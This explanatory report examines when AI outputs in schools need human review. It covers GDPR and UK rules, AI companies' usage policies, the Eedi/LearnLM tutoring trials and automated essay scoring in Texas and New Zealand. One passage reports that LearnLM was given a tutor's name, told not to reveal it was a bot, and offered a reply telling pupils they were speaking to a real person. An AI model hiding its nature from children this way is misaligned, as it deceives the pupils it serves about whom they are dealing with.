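### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers decisions about a person, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act covers the design of a system. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can still make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must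 let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

A single hint about fractions has no such effect, but an examination grade very likely does if it stops a pupil from getting a college place. The European Commission notes that educational systems on the high-risk list may lead to automated decisions under Article 22. Unlike the high-risk rules, this article already applies, so a European examination board can't wait until December 2027 to address the question.

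Human involvement also has a different effect under each law. If an examiner reads a script, considers the AI's grade and sometimes changes it, the board's decision isn't solely automated and Article 22 doesn't apply, but the AI system is still high-risk under the AI Act. European data protection authorities have long held that the person must have real influence over the decision, so Article 22 would probably still apply if an examiner clicked "approve" on 200 grades without opening the scripts.

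In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled on a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. By analogy, an AI mark that a school almost always adopts might count as the decision, even though a teacher formally issues the grade. No one has tested that argument on school grades, and the comparison with a lender could be poor because a teacher knows the pupil.

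Article 22 also doesn't always require review before release. A board with a valid exception could release automated grades and offer each pupil a human re-mark on request. But this protects only pupils who ask, and a pupil whose grade is too high has no reason to.

### British rules and product standards

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 generally allows organisations to make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement, as long as they provide certain safeguards. They must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive information, such as data about health or ethnicity.

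For most automated grades, British data protection law requires a later review if someone requests it. Examination rules can be stricter. Ofqual, which regulates qualifications in England, stated in 2024 that an awarding body would not comply with its rules if it used AI as the sole marker of students' work. A British examination board has to check both, because data protection law might permit an arrangement that the board's regulator doesn't.

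England's Department for Education has also published product safety standards for generative AI in schools. They cover areas such as filtering harmful content, keeping records of what pupils and the AI write, protecting personal data and testing products before release. Products should also alert school staff when a pupil looks for harmful material or reveals something that suggests they are at risk. The standards contain no general requirement for a teacher to approve each reply.

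This fits the earlier argument for releasing hints at once and involving staff when a pupil may be at risk. However, an alert brings in staff only after the pupil has written the message, and usually after the AI has replied, so the AI's immediate reply has to be safe without their help.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's usage policies

AI companies set their own conditions for organisations that use their models. These conditions are contracts, and the companies enforce them mainly by restricting or ending access. The conditions already apply, including to customers in countries that have no law on AI in schools.

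Anthropic's *Usage Policy* comes closer to a rule on prior review than any of the AI Act's education provisions. It requires a qualified person to "meaningfully review" AI recommendations in eleven high-risk areas, with authority to change them, before anyone delivers them as advice or uses them to carry out a decision. The reviewer needs enough training or experience to judge the output in that field and remains responsible for what goes out. The person affected must also be told that AI was involved.

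In education, the requirement applies to:

- accepting, turning down or ranking applicants
- marking any test, other than a multiple-choice one, whose result decides whether someone gains a place, graduates or receives a licence or certificate
- granting, denying or revoking a professional licence or certification
- deciding that a student has committed academic misconduct, or suspending or expelling one

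Requiring a qualified reviewer addresses a problem that Article 14 leaves mostly to the deployer. The raters who accepted the false account of DNA copying would probably not qualify to review a biology examination. Anthropic doesn't specify how long a meaningful review takes or what share of errors a reviewer should catch, so a board could still formally comply even if its examiner rushed the reviews.

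The policy does not cover work in which the model makes no judgement about the person. For example, a school can have the model apply a fixed formula to a teacher's marks, or help a pupil understand a grade that a qualified examiner has already given. Even for a practice hint, a chatbot must tell users that they are dealing with AI, and a product for under-18s must follow Anthropic's additional guidelines for minors.

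Anthropic also waives prior review for certain decisions that are wholly favourable to the person. An organisation may use an AI recommendation at once to:

- pay an insurance claim
- approve cover for care that a clinician has ordered
- grant eligibility for a healthcare service
- grant or continue a public benefit

Partial approval doesn't qualify, because none of the four deals with a school's decision about a pupil. A board therefore can't release passing results unchecked and have examiners review only the fails.

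The waiver fits the formula. If an insurer wrongly pays a claim, the patient loses nothing, whereas waiting for a reviewer could delay treatment. The low stakes and the potential harm from delay both favour immediate release. Anthropic doesn't explain why it left education out, but a wrongly favourable decision in education can harm other people. Licensing an unqualified nurse endangers patients, and admitting one applicant to a full course means rejecting another. The argument is weaker for a school certificate with no limit on passes, where an overgenerous grade does less obvious harm.

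The Commission treats AI that determines eligibility for scholarships as high-risk, but Anthropic doesn't mention scholarships under education. A government-funded scholarship could plausibly count as a public benefit, in which case an AI could perhaps award it in full, but not refuse it, without prior review.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, are shorter and much vaguer. They prohibit the "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review", and education is one of those areas. The ban covers any step, such as making a decision or submitting a form, that materially affects someone's rights, safety, access to essential services or "other consequential interests". A printed copy of the October 2025 version refers to high-stakes "decisions" instead. The change to "actions" makes it harder to argue that the rule doesn't cover an AI agent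 that sends a grade to a college but didn't decide it.

OpenAI doesn't list the educational actions it regards as high-stakes. Marking in general can't be one of them, because OpenAI's terms for teacher accounts include "learning assessment" among the permitted uses. The policy also doesn't specify who should review these actions or when. A ban on automation without human review most naturally means someone checks before the action takes effect, but an exam board that offered re-marks afterwards might claim to comply. OpenAI can also grant individual partners exceptions to some of its restrictions, so two boards doing the same thing might be subject to different rules.

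### Five outputs under three sets of rules

The table shows how these rules apply to the invented platform's four outputs and to an essay worth 10% of a course grade, assuming that the high-risk rules have taken effect and that the platform uses a model from the company whose policy is being applied. In Anthropic's column, "prior review" means review by a qualified person.

| Output | EU AI Act, as the European Commission reads it | Anthropic | OpenAI |
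|---|---|---|---|
| Maths hint | Not high-risk | No prior review | Probably no review |
| Practice essay score | Not high-risk while it only supports learning | No prior review | Probably no review |
| End-of-unit report | Not high-risk if it only helps plan lessons; high-risk if meant to inform grades or placement | No prior review for planning lessons; unclear for grades or placement | Probably no review for planning lessons; unclear for grades or placement |
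| Essay worth 10% of a course grade | High-risk | Probably no prior review; unclear if it decides whether a student graduates | Unclear |
| Final examination grade | High-risk, but no express rule that a person approves each grade | Prior review, unless the test is multiple-choice | Human review, but the timing is unclear |

The Commission and Anthropic differ most over the essay worth 10% of the course grade. The Commission asks whether a mark counts towards the final result, and this one does. Anthropic asks whether the assessment determines something like graduation, which a single essay rarely does. If the AI marks the essay ten points too low out of 100, the course grade falls by one point. For most students that changes nothing, but a student who should have finished half a point above the pass mark would fail the course.

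Anthropic's wording is also hard to apply when small marks add up. Suppose a required course consists of ten essays worth 10% each. Together they determine whether a student graduates, though no single essay does. A school that applied the policy to each essay separately could release every mark without prior review, while a more cautious school would treat the ten as one assessment. The EU rule avoids this difficulty by covering every mark that counts, but it classifies a system that marks a small quiz the same way as one that marks a final examination. Article 14 can still allow lighter oversight for the quiz.

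The disagreement over the end-of-unit report is about placement. The Commission treats a system that recommends pupils for an advanced class as high-risk. Anthropic's list refers to "applicants", which fits university admissions better than a head of department sorting a year group. OpenAI might regard a term in the wrong class as affecting a pupil's "consequential interests", but its policy gives no way to tell how much harm is enough.

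The EU AI Act has the longest list of duties for exam grading, but it does not expressly require a person to review grades before they are released. The Commission's classification brings requirements for testing, records and oversight of the whole system. Anthropic's policy requires little of that, but it does require a person to review each grade first. New Zealand's scoring system sends only some machine-scored writing to human markers, and Article 14 of the Act could allow such an arrangement. A board that used Anthropic's model to grade writing for a certificate could not do the same, because a person would have to review every grade, even where the model's confidence score was high.

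The rules also differ on multiple-choice tests. Anthropic exempts them, presumably because checking answers against a key takes almost no judgment. The Commission has no matching exemption for tests that count. A company might argue that applying a key is a narrow procedural task, but the draft doesn't discuss that case, and software that only applies a simple answer key may not be AI.

The rules can differ widely on academic misconduct, which isn't in the table. The European Commission describes a proctor who suspects a student of cheating in an online test and asks an AI to analyse the student's typing and mouse movements. The AI reports that the behaviour is consistent with cheating, and the proctor decides what to do. The Commission would exempt this system because it improves work that the proctor has already done. That is a generous reading, because evaluating a particular student's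 behaviour looks a lot like profiling. Anthropic requires qualified review before anyone acts on an AI's finding of misconduct. The proctor's decision might satisfy that requirement, but only if the proctor knows enough to question the report.

A platform that works in several countries or uses several models could follow the strictest rule that might apply to each output. Of the five outputs in the table, examination grades would then need prior review, as probably would any report or essay that could decide a pupil's class or qualification. Hints and true practice scores would stay in the immediate-release tier. The platform would also need to recheck its tiers whenever it changed supplier. If it moved from Anthropic's model to OpenAI's, for example, the contract would no longer specify who has to review a grade or when, even though a wrong mark would do the same harm.

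## Tutoring messages with and without a tutor's approval

Google and Eedi had tutors approve every message when they tested an AI tutor in 2025, although the AI Act and the AI companies' policies don't clearly require prior review of a maths hint. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* describes the trial, in which 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British secondary schools used Eedi in maths lessons for about an hour a week over seven weeks. The 17 tutors were all qualified teachers.

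The researchers randomly assigned 91 pupils to receive written hints and 74 to receive tutoring by chat. Whenever one of the 74 needed help, the platform chose at random between a human tutor working alone and LearnLM with a tutor reviewing every draft, so the same pupil might chat with a person about one topic and with the supervised AI about the next.

### One message from draft to delivery

Eedi's questions are multiple-choice, and each wrong option matches a common misconception. When a pupil in the tutoring group chose a wrong option, the platform alerted the tutors on standby and one opened a chat. If LearnLM was randomly chosen, the platform sent the model the question, the pupil's answer, an explanation of the likely misconception, and the pupil's year group and predicted score. The model was instructed to ask short guiding questions, one at a time, without giving away the answer.

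In a conversation about the highest common factor of 6 and 9, LearnLM drafted a message asking the pupil to show how they got 2. The supervising tutor changed the 2 to a 3, and the platform sent the corrected message. Without review, a pupil who had apparently given the right answer would have been asked to explain a wrong one. After a chat ended, the platform asked the pupil to try the original question again.

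The pupil's screen looked the same whether a person or LearnLM was writing. Pupils were told when they agreed to take part that tutors might use AI, but LearnLM was given a tutor's name and instructed not to reveal that it was a bot. One suggested reply to rude pupils was a reminder that they were speaking to a real person, which is partly true only if a teacher approves every message. A platform that stopped reviewing messages would therefore have to change what it tells pupils, and some might make less effort if they knew they were writing to a machine.

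### How much the pupils learned

The table shows the trial's estimates of how often pupils succeeded after each kind of help.

| Outcome | Written hint | Human tutor | AI with a tutor's review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question right on the second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any later question in the unit right | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question on the next topic right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

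The last row is the best measure of learning, because pupils answered the new question without help. The supervised AI's lead over human tutors was 5.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +12.4. The researchers estimated a 93.6% probability that the supervised AI was better. That figure may be slightly too high, because the comparison uses about 700 answers from only 74 pupils, and the statistical model, as the paper describes it, adjusts for each pupil's earlier performance but not for repeated answers from the same pupil. The lead over written hints was clearer, at 10.1 points (4.6 to 15.4). Pupils answered the new question on the same day, so the trial didn't test whether they remembered anything a month later.

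Tutors approved every LearnLM message that pupils received in the trial, so these results measure LearnLM and its tutors working together. They don't show that AI can be a reliable teaching tool "on its own", as Stanford SCALE, a Stanford University research initiative, suggests in its *Research Notes*. Without review, the AI might have done as well or better, or pupils whom the tutors kept working might have stopped.

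### What the tutors changed

LearnLM drafted 3,617 messages, and tutors sent 74.4% of them unedited. Including drafts in which tutors changed only one or two characters raises the figure to 76.4%. These edits nearly always removed or replaced an emoji, but one corrected a 2 to a 3, so the length of an edit is a poor guide to its importance.

Of the tutors' 926 edits, including tiny ones, 44.3% changed the pace of the conversation, 33.6% made a message clearer or more accurate, and 19.5% adjusted its tone.

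Edits to pace usually let a pupil move on. In one case, a pupil had chosen the right answer to an algebra question, and LearnLM drafted a question about why it was right. The tutor replaced the draft with a one-line explanation. All five tutors the researchers interviewed brought up this problem with pace, and one said that pupils "just got frustrated" and lost interest in the question. According to Eedi's *AI in Education #7*, the larger edits tended to come at the end of conversations, when a tutor could tell that the pupil had understood.

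It is unclear whether these edits helped pupils learn. Bibi Groot, Eedi's chief impact officer, suspects that LearnLM did better than human tutors because it kept asking pupils to reason, whereas experienced teachers diagnosed the mistake and fixed it as fast as they could. If she is right, a tutor who cut LearnLM's questioning short may have removed part of what made it effective. A pupil who has just ruled out one of four options has a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly, so an extra question is sometimes worth the irritation. But a pupil who is irritated enough to close the chat learns nothing more from it. Only a comparison with unedited messages could show which effect was larger.

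LearnLM's instructions may have caused some of the trouble. They told it to end the session once a pupil had the right answer, but also allowed it to "dig deeper" in case the pupil was guessing. A developer could replace that choice with a fixed rule, such as asking one follow-up question and then returning to the lesson. The instructions also asked for a creative variety of emojis, which tutors spent time deleting. Better instructions could prevent the need for edits like these without anyone reading each message.

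Other edits depended on knowing the pupil. One tutor liked to greet pupils she had already helped, which LearnLM couldn't do because it had no record of earlier chats. A platform could supply that record, though a greeting from software may mean less to a pupil than one from a teacher who remembers them.

### Errors that tutors may have approved

The researchers found no harmful content in the drafts and five factual errors, a rate of 0.14%. No More Marking, an assessment company, calls this rate extremely impressive and notes that the researchers did not report an error rate for the human tutors.

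The count of five harmful or incorrect drafts is incomplete. After the trial, an AI model sorted the tutors' edits by purpose, then researchers and two tutors checked the sorting and flagged any harmful or incorrect drafts. The appendix shows that this process covered only the 926 drafts that tutors had edited or rewritten, not the 2,691 they sent unchanged. The count would therefore leave out any error that a tutor missed during a lesson and sent unchanged, but the 0.14% rate is calculated as if all 3,617 drafts had been checked.

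The number of missed errors depends on the tutors' catch rate, which nobody measured. If tutors noticed 44% of errors, as Dong and colleagues' raters did with planted ones, LearnLM made about 11 errors, six of which reached pupils. If they noticed only 10%, LearnLM made 50, an error rate of 1.4%, which is still far below the 37.5% at which review became worthwhile in the hypothetical fractions hint example. The undercount therefore matters when quoting the error rate, but it hardly affects whether a platform should review messages solely to catch factual errors.

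The kind of error matters too. Most of the five errors were misstatements of the pupil's answer or of a detail in the question. One draft told a pupil who had chosen "impossible" that they had chosen "certain", and another contained the word for "triangle" in Chinese characters. Pupils have a fair chance of spotting such slips because they know what they answered. None of the five was a false rule, which would be much harder to recognise.

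### The price of reviewing each message

After the trial, six tutors held simulated sessions with six colleagues playing pupils. Tutors working alone could handle 2.3 chats at once, and those supervising LearnLM could handle 3.5. Supervised chats lasted longer (5.1 minutes against 3.9), but the paper estimates that each tutor could complete 41 an hour, up from 35. The estimated cost of a session fell from £1.00 to £0.86, nearly all of it tutors' pay, since the AI's computing cost was less than half a penny. A company could save almost all of that £0.86 by dropping review, which is a good reason for someone else to judge whether it should.

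These figures allow a rough test of the formula with real edits. A tutor who handles 41 sessions an hour, with about eight AI messages in each, spends about 11 seconds on each message. The pupil waits at least as long, so each review takes at least 22 seconds of their combined time.

On the other side are the benefits of the edits, for which the minutes have to be invented:

- If each of the five factual errors would have cost a pupil five minutes after later recovery, correcting them saved 0.4 seconds per message sent.
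- Suppose that each of the roughly 311 edits for clarity saved one minute. That adds about 5 seconds per message.
- If each of the roughly 410 edits to pace also saved one minute, they add about 7 seconds.

The total is about 12 seconds, so immediate release is still better. But if one pace edit in twenty also stopped a pupil from giving up for the last 30 minutes of a lesson, that would add another 10 seconds, and the two options would be about equal.

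The earlier calculation for the fractions hint counted only errors, but most of the tutors' edits in this trial didn't correct errors. Whether a platform should keep reviewing messages may therefore depend more on whether the AI can learn when to stop asking questions than on its accuracy.

### The larger trial in 2026

Google DeepMind and Eedi began a second trial in spring 2026. Eedi's *Launched* reports that the trial involves 1,525 pupils in Years 8 to 10 at ten British schools over 12 weeks. Pupils receive written and recorded materials, a human tutor, an AI tutor given information only about the current question, or an AI tutor also given the pupil's history.

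The design fixes some weaknesses of the 2025 trial. According to the registration, Eedi's *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026), each pupil stays with one kind of help throughout, and the main outcome is a standardised maths test, STAR Maths. The trial can therefore detect benefits that accumulate over a term, but it may still be too short. An earlier two-year trial of the Eedi platform found no clear benefit after six months and a moderate one after twelve.

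Eedi expected to publish results by September 2026, but none appear to be out as of early December. The results won't settle whether AI messages need human review, because a human tutor reviews every message in both AI groups. The trial is mainly meant to test whether giving the AI a pupil's history makes it a better tutor.

### Having tutors step in on alerts

Eedi doesn't intend to review every message for ever. Groot describes a plan for immediate release with later review, in which the AI runs independently and the platform alerts a human moderator when a conversation goes off track. In KRDO's *AI tutors, with a little human help, offer ‘reliable’ instruction, study finds*, she suggests that tutors could step in when a pupil derails the conversation or has a misconception that the AI can't correct.

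The main reason is capacity. Eedi employs about 25 tutors, according to Groot. If all were on duty and each supervised 3.5 chats, they could cover about 88 pupils at once, or three classes. If only one chat in ten triggered an alert, a tutor who can handle 35 chats an hour alone could look after about 350, although reading back through each conversation would lower that number.

Alerts would catch some of the problems that tutors fixed in 2025 better than others. Software can easily detect that the AI is still asking questions after a pupil has given the right answer, or that a pupil has failed three times. It can also look for messages such as "can I go now?", but by then the pupil is already annoyed, and a tutor reading each draft could act sooner. An alert might catch a misquoted answer if the pupil objects. Alerts would probably miss a pupil who politely accepts a wrong method, because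 that conversation looks like a success.

Eedi has not announced a trial of this plan by name, but one trial comes close. In *Bridging the Gap*, Goel (2026) registered a study of Eedi in 28 British schools during the 2026–27 school year, with a planned 15,000 pupils. After a wrong answer, the AI opens a dialogue, and a live tutor joins if the pupil asks for help. The registration doesn't state whether anyone reviews the AI's messages first. If nobody does, pupils have to recognise when they need a person, and a pupil whom the AI has misled may not. Eedi's planned American trial keeps a human in the loop, according to *Announcing the first US RCT of our constrained AI Tutor with Accelerate* (2026).

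### When the AI advises the tutor

Another way to keep a person between the AI and the pupil is to have the AI suggest replies while the tutor writes the messages. *Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested this with an American company that tutors pupils by chat. When tutors clicked a button, the system offered three possible replies, which they could edit, replace with new ones or ignore. Pupils saw only what the tutor chose to send.

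Researchers randomly gave some of the trial's 783 tutors access to the tool for seven weeks in spring 2024. The tutors' 1,013 pupils were in grades 3 to 6 and had scored below grade level in maths. Pupils passed the short test at the end of a session 66% of the time if their tutor had access, compared with 62% otherwise. The gain was largest among pupils of the lowest-rated tutors, with a pass rate of 65% with access and 56% without. The trial found no significant effect on end-of-year maths scores, but pupils switched between tutors with and without the tool, which made an effect harder to detect.

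The researchers estimate that using the tool in a session, rather than just having access to it, raised the pass rate by 14 points. The average gain from access was 4 points, which implies that tutors used the tool in only about three sessions in ten.

This also counts as prior review, but the tutor's task differs from that of Eedi's supervisors. A supervisor who stops paying attention can keep clicking "approve" and the AI's drafts will still go out, whereas a tutor who ignores Tutor CoPilot has to write the reply. In interviews, some tutors complained that the suggestions were "too smart" for the pupil's grade and needed simplifying, which suggests that these tutors were reading them. However, the design saves few hours because a tutor still has to run every conversation. It also helps weaker tutors most, and they may be the least able to tell when a suggestion is wrong.

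### When the AI answers pupils directly

*Teaching with Gemini* (LearnLM Team at Google and Fab AI, 2026) reports a trial in Sierra Leone with 1,763 pupils in 48 junior secondary maths classes. The researchers asked teachers to use Gemini's Guided Learning, which leads pupils through a problem with questions, in half of their lessons for eight weeks. Teachers supervised the lessons, but Gemini answered pupils directly. Pupils' scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations (p = 0.029), and Google's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* equates the gains with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress.

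*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) describes a two-year trial in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Pupils used Khan Academy, a website of lessons and exercises, with its AI tutor Khanmigo during their existing daily sessions for extra help in maths. The researchers had Khanmigo coach pupils instead of giving them answers. The gains were small, and similar to those from Khan Academy without an AI tutor. Pupils seldom used Khanmigo, and who reviews the messages makes no difference to a pupil who never opens the chat.

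The table sets out how people supervised the AI in each trial.

| Trial | Who writes to the pupil | Human check | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Eedi, 2025 | AI | Tutor approves every message | Human tutor; written hints |
| Google and Eedi, 2026 | AI | Tutor approves every message | Human tutor; written and recorded materials |
| Tutor CoPilot | Human tutor, with AI suggestions | Tutor chooses what to send | Tutors without the AI |
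| Sierra Leone | AI | Teacher runs the lesson | Classes without Gemini |
| Tennessee | AI | Existing school sessions, no approval of each message | Pupils without Khanmigo |

Comparing the rows can't show whether Eedi's tutors are necessary, because each trial measured its AI against a different alternative. Pupils in Sierra Leone gained a quarter of a standard deviation without prior review, but their classes may have had few other sources of help, whereas Eedi's pupils in 2025 could easily reach a qualified teacher. The trials also differed in their tests, pupils, lesson times and AI models. Any of these differences could outweigh the effect of review.

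Results also vary widely among tools that answer learners directly. In *Same researcher, opposite results*, Barshay (2026) describes the promising signs for struggling middle-school pupils and a second study by the same researcher, in which an AI assistant reduced college students' engagement and lowered their grades. Both groups received the AI's responses immediately, so immediate release can't explain the difference.

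In contrast to Eedi's result, Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* found AI maths tutoring fast and largely accurate, but less effective than one-to-one teaching by a person. This fits the edits in the 2025 trial, where tutors often had to correct the teaching but rarely the maths.

One set of trials varied the human support while keeping the AI the same. The 74's *Even With Human Help, Kids Need Motivation to Use AI Tutors* reports that Stanford researchers assigned 355 young pupils to use an AI reading tutor either alone or with support from a human tutor. But having an adult beside a child is different from having an adult approve each message, and encouragement may help a seven-year-old more than any correction to the AI's text.

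Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) counted 52 studies able to show cause and effect in November, up from 20 in March, with the fastest growth in studies of tools that pupils use themselves. But more trials comparing an AI tutor with ordinary lessons will not show what a tutor's approval adds.

### A trial that would isolate prior review

Such a trial would have to use the same AI, instructions and questions for everyone, and vary only how the AI's drafts reach pupils. It could randomly assign pupils to immediate release, to review by a tutor before release, as in the 2025 trial, or to a delay-only group. In the delay-only group, a tutor would review each draft as usual, but the platform would then send the AI's original unless the tutor had marked it as harmful.

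Comparing immediate release with prior review would show the overall effect of review, which is what a platform needs to know. The delay-only group would help explain that effect. If its pupils did worse than those with immediate release, the wait was harmful, and if they did worse than those with prior review, the edits were useful. One weakness is that tutors would soon notice from the conversation that their edits had not gone out, and might take less care.

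All pupils should be told the same thing about who writes the messages. If only the pupils whose messages were approved by a tutor first believed they were talking to a teacher, the trial would partly measure the effect of that belief. Every group would also need the same alerts for pupils who seem distressed, since the trial is meant to test the review of ordinary maths messages, not child protection.

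Pupils would stay in one group for at least a term, and preferably a year given Eedi's earlier results, before taking a standardised test without AI. The researchers would also record how long pupils waited, how often they gave up and how much time tutors spent. Separate teachers could check a random sample of drafts from every group for errors, without knowing which ones a tutor had changed. That would give the AI's true error rate and the share of errors tutors caught, which are both missing from the 2025 trial.

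The trial would need to be fairly large to test whether immediate release is worse by more than a small amount, such as 0.1 standard deviations. If earlier test scores explain half of the variation between pupils, a standard calculation gives about 785 pupils per group for an 80% chance of ruling out a loss of that size when there is no true difference. Three groups would take about 2,350 pupils, one and a half times as many as Eedi's 2026 trial. Even then, the trial could measure only average learning and common mistakes, since a very rare harmful message might not appear.

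It may be fair to send unreviewed messages to some of these pupils, because Eedi's AI discusses one maths question at a time and tutors found nothing harmful in the drafts they changed in 2025. Millions of children can already use unsupervised chatbots, but that does little to justify a school doing the same. The researchers could begin with a few classes and agree beforehand on an error rate at which they would stop.

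Tutors would be the main expense, but only two of the groups need them. A study as large as Goel's, with roughly 7,000 pupils using Eedi, could assign 785 pupils to prior review, another 785 to a delay, and the rest to immediate release. Tutors would then review messages for fewer than a quarter of the pupils.

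## Practice scores, examination scores and which ones go to a human marker

A tutor who reviews hints has to read each one to find out whether it needs changing. Essay scores are easier to sort because software can estimate how likely each score is to match a human marker's, and its distance from the pass mark is known. An examination board can use both measures for routing, sending some scripts to human markers and releasing the scores for the rest.

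### How software scores an essay

Automated essay scoring software learns from essays that people have marked, then predicts the mark that a trained person would give a new essay. Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* describes the engine used for the reading and writing part of STAAR, the state's school tests. The engine measures features of the writing, such as grammar, spelling, paragraphing and sentence variety, along with features that reflect its meaning. Two models estimate the probability of each possible mark, and the engine combines their estimates and awards the most likely mark.

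The developers kept back 15% of the human-marked answers to check the engine on work it had not seen. They first trained it on answers from earlier trials of the questions. After pupils sat the real test, the developers retrained the engine on some of that spring's answers and rescored everything.

Separate rules cover answers that are hardly essays. In spring 2024 the engine gave zero, with no human check, to essays of eight words or fewer and to essays copied mostly from the question or the reading passage. These two groups made up almost 9% of essays. The engine sent answers full of unfamiliar words to expert markers, who gave zero to at least 97% of them. The agency suggests that it might stop sending these answers to markers, which makes sense because the check almost never changes a score.

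Because the engine learns to imitate human marks, it can also learn the markers' mistakes. If the markers it learned from scored unusual essays too low, the engine will probably do the same, and comparing its scores with those of similar markers won't reveal the problem.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is exact agreement, the share of essays to which the software and a person give the same mark. It treats a one-point difference and a three-point difference as equally bad. Quadratic weighted kappa squares each difference, so large ones count for much more, and also corrects for agreement by chance:

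kappa = 1 − (average squared difference) / (average squared difference expected by chance).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

For example, a teacher marks ten practice essays on a scale of 1 to 4 and gives them 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4. Two hypothetical programs mark the same essays.

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Where it differs from the teacher | Gives one 2 a 3, and one 3 a 2 | Gives one 4 a 1 |
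| Exact agreement | 80% | 90% |
| Average squared difference | (1 + 1) / 10 = 0.2 | 9 / 10 = 0.9 |
| Expected by chance | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Kappa | 1 − 0.2 / 2.1 = 0.90 | 1 − 0.9 / 2.1 = 0.57 |

The chance figure is the average squared difference over all 100 pairs of one teacher mark and one program mark, with ten marks from each. Program B matches the teacher's marks more often, but it gives the lowest possible mark to one of the two best essays, and its kappa is much lower.

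Kappa's correction for chance matters when most essays get the same mark. *NZQA Automated Text Scoring (ATS) review* (Dong and Darr, 2026) gives the full counts for New Zealand's national writing test. On one question, human markers gave 3 out of 4 for structure to 77% of the answers they marked. A program that gave every answer a 3 would have had 77% exact agreement and a kappa of zero. The real software's exact agreement was only six percentage points higher, at 83%, but its kappa was 0.775.

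Even when kappa is high, many pupils can get a different mark from the one a person would give. When the Texas engine scored the ideas in grade 4 essays from 0 to 6, its kappa was 0.87 in a random sample, but only 49% of its scores matched the final human score exactly, and almost 11% were two or more points away. Kappa mainly reflects how well the software separates strong essays from weak ones across the whole group, not how many pupils would receive the wrong result.

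Human markers also disagree with each other. Dong, Darr and Lawes (2026), in *NZCER review of NZQA's internal Automated Text Scoring (ATS) Model Performance*, put the typical kappa between two markers at about 0.6 for each element of a mark scheme. Software can do better, probably because it has learned from many markers and doesn't copy any one marker's habits. When the software's score differs from a single marker's, the marker may be wrong.

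### Chow's rule

In a 1970 paper on pattern recognition, C. K. Chow worked out when a machine should decline to classify an item. Applied to marking, the rule is to send a script to a person when the expected cost of a machine error is greater than the cost of review:

(1 − confidence) × cost of an error > cost of review.

If a wrong score would waste 100 minutes of a pupil's time and a review takes ten minutes, a person should mark every script for which the software's confidence is below 90%. This applies the earlier break-even rule to each script, using the chance that its score is wrong instead of the average error rate. The 90% threshold is based on a reviewer who is always right. If the reviewer catches only 60% of errors, review is worth less and the threshold falls to about 83%.

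Chow's rule needs confidence levels that are accurate probabilities, so that about nine in ten scores with 90% confidence are right. Texas instead ranks students' answers by confidence, and in 2024 it sent roughly the lowest tenth to human markers. This makes it easy to plan how many markers are needed, but the risk of wrong scores can still vary. If one year's questions are unusually hard for the engine to score, many answers just above the cut-off may need review too.

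The ranking picked out answers that were hard to score. On short answers, the engine matched the human score 87.1% of the time in the random sample but only 72.5% of the time among low-confidence answers, and its average kappa fell from 0.86 to 0.61. Human markers also agreed with each other less often on the low-confidence answers (78.9%, against 84.8% in the random sample), so some of these answers were hard for people to mark too.

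The original and retrained versions of the engine each flagged about a tenth of short answers as low-confidence, and together they flagged about 16%. By a rough calculation from the averages, these answers contained about a third of all disagreements between the engine and human markers. The other two-thirds were among answers the engine scored with higher confidence. Reviewing those as well would take many more markers, so it helps to know which disagreements would affect the pupil.

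### Closeness to the pass mark

Suppose a writing test has a pass mark of 20 out of 32 and a review takes ten minutes. A pupil loses 1,000 minutes from a wrong pass or fail, but only five from a wrong score that doesn't change the result.

The software gives Amir 20 and is 90% confident in that score. If it is wrong, a careful marker would give him 19 and he would fail. The expected harm of releasing his score is 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 minutes, so a person should mark his script. The software gives Beth 28 and is only 60% confident, but if it is wrong, a careful marker would give her 27 or 29. The expected harm of releasing her score is 0.4 × 5 = 2 minutes, so the board should release it. A rule based only on confidence in the exact score would send Beth's script to a marker before Amir's.

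Sending only the scores close to the pass mark to a human marker isn't enough either. Carla also scores 28, which is far from the pass mark, but she copied most of her essay from the question paper and the software didn't notice. A human marker would give her 6. A board therefore needs one test for scores that could easily fall on the other side of the pass mark, and another for scripts that the software may have completely misjudged.

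### New Zealand's writing test

New Zealand uses both tests. The New Zealand Qualifications Authority (NZQA) runs a national writing test twice a year as part of the literacy requirement for the country's main school qualification. Each student writes two pieces, which markers score from 0 to 4 for accuracy, content, language and structure, and the student either achieves the standard or doesn't.

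Software has scored every script submitted digitally since May 2025. NZQA and NZQA's *Official Information Act Request* (2025) describe the routing that May, which worked roughly as follows:

1. The software scores both pieces of writing.
2. If it flags either piece as low-confidence, for example because the piece is very short or repetitive, both go to a human marker.
3. If a score is at the pass boundary or within 1.5 points of it, both pieces go to a human marker.
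4. The marker scores them without seeing the software's scores.
5. If the human and machine results differ, the human result stands.
6. The software's result stands for everyone else.

In all, 43 markers handled 20,128 responses, which NZQA puts at over 36% of the number of students who submitted work. Each student writes two pieces, and the NZCER review of the same event counts 37,469 individual non-blank essays marked by both people and software. The 20,128 "responses" are therefore probably pairs of essays, one pair per student, or about 470 pairs for each marker.

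Step 4 is called blind re-marking. It protects against anchoring and gives NZQA a fair measure of how often people and software agree, because neither has influenced the other.

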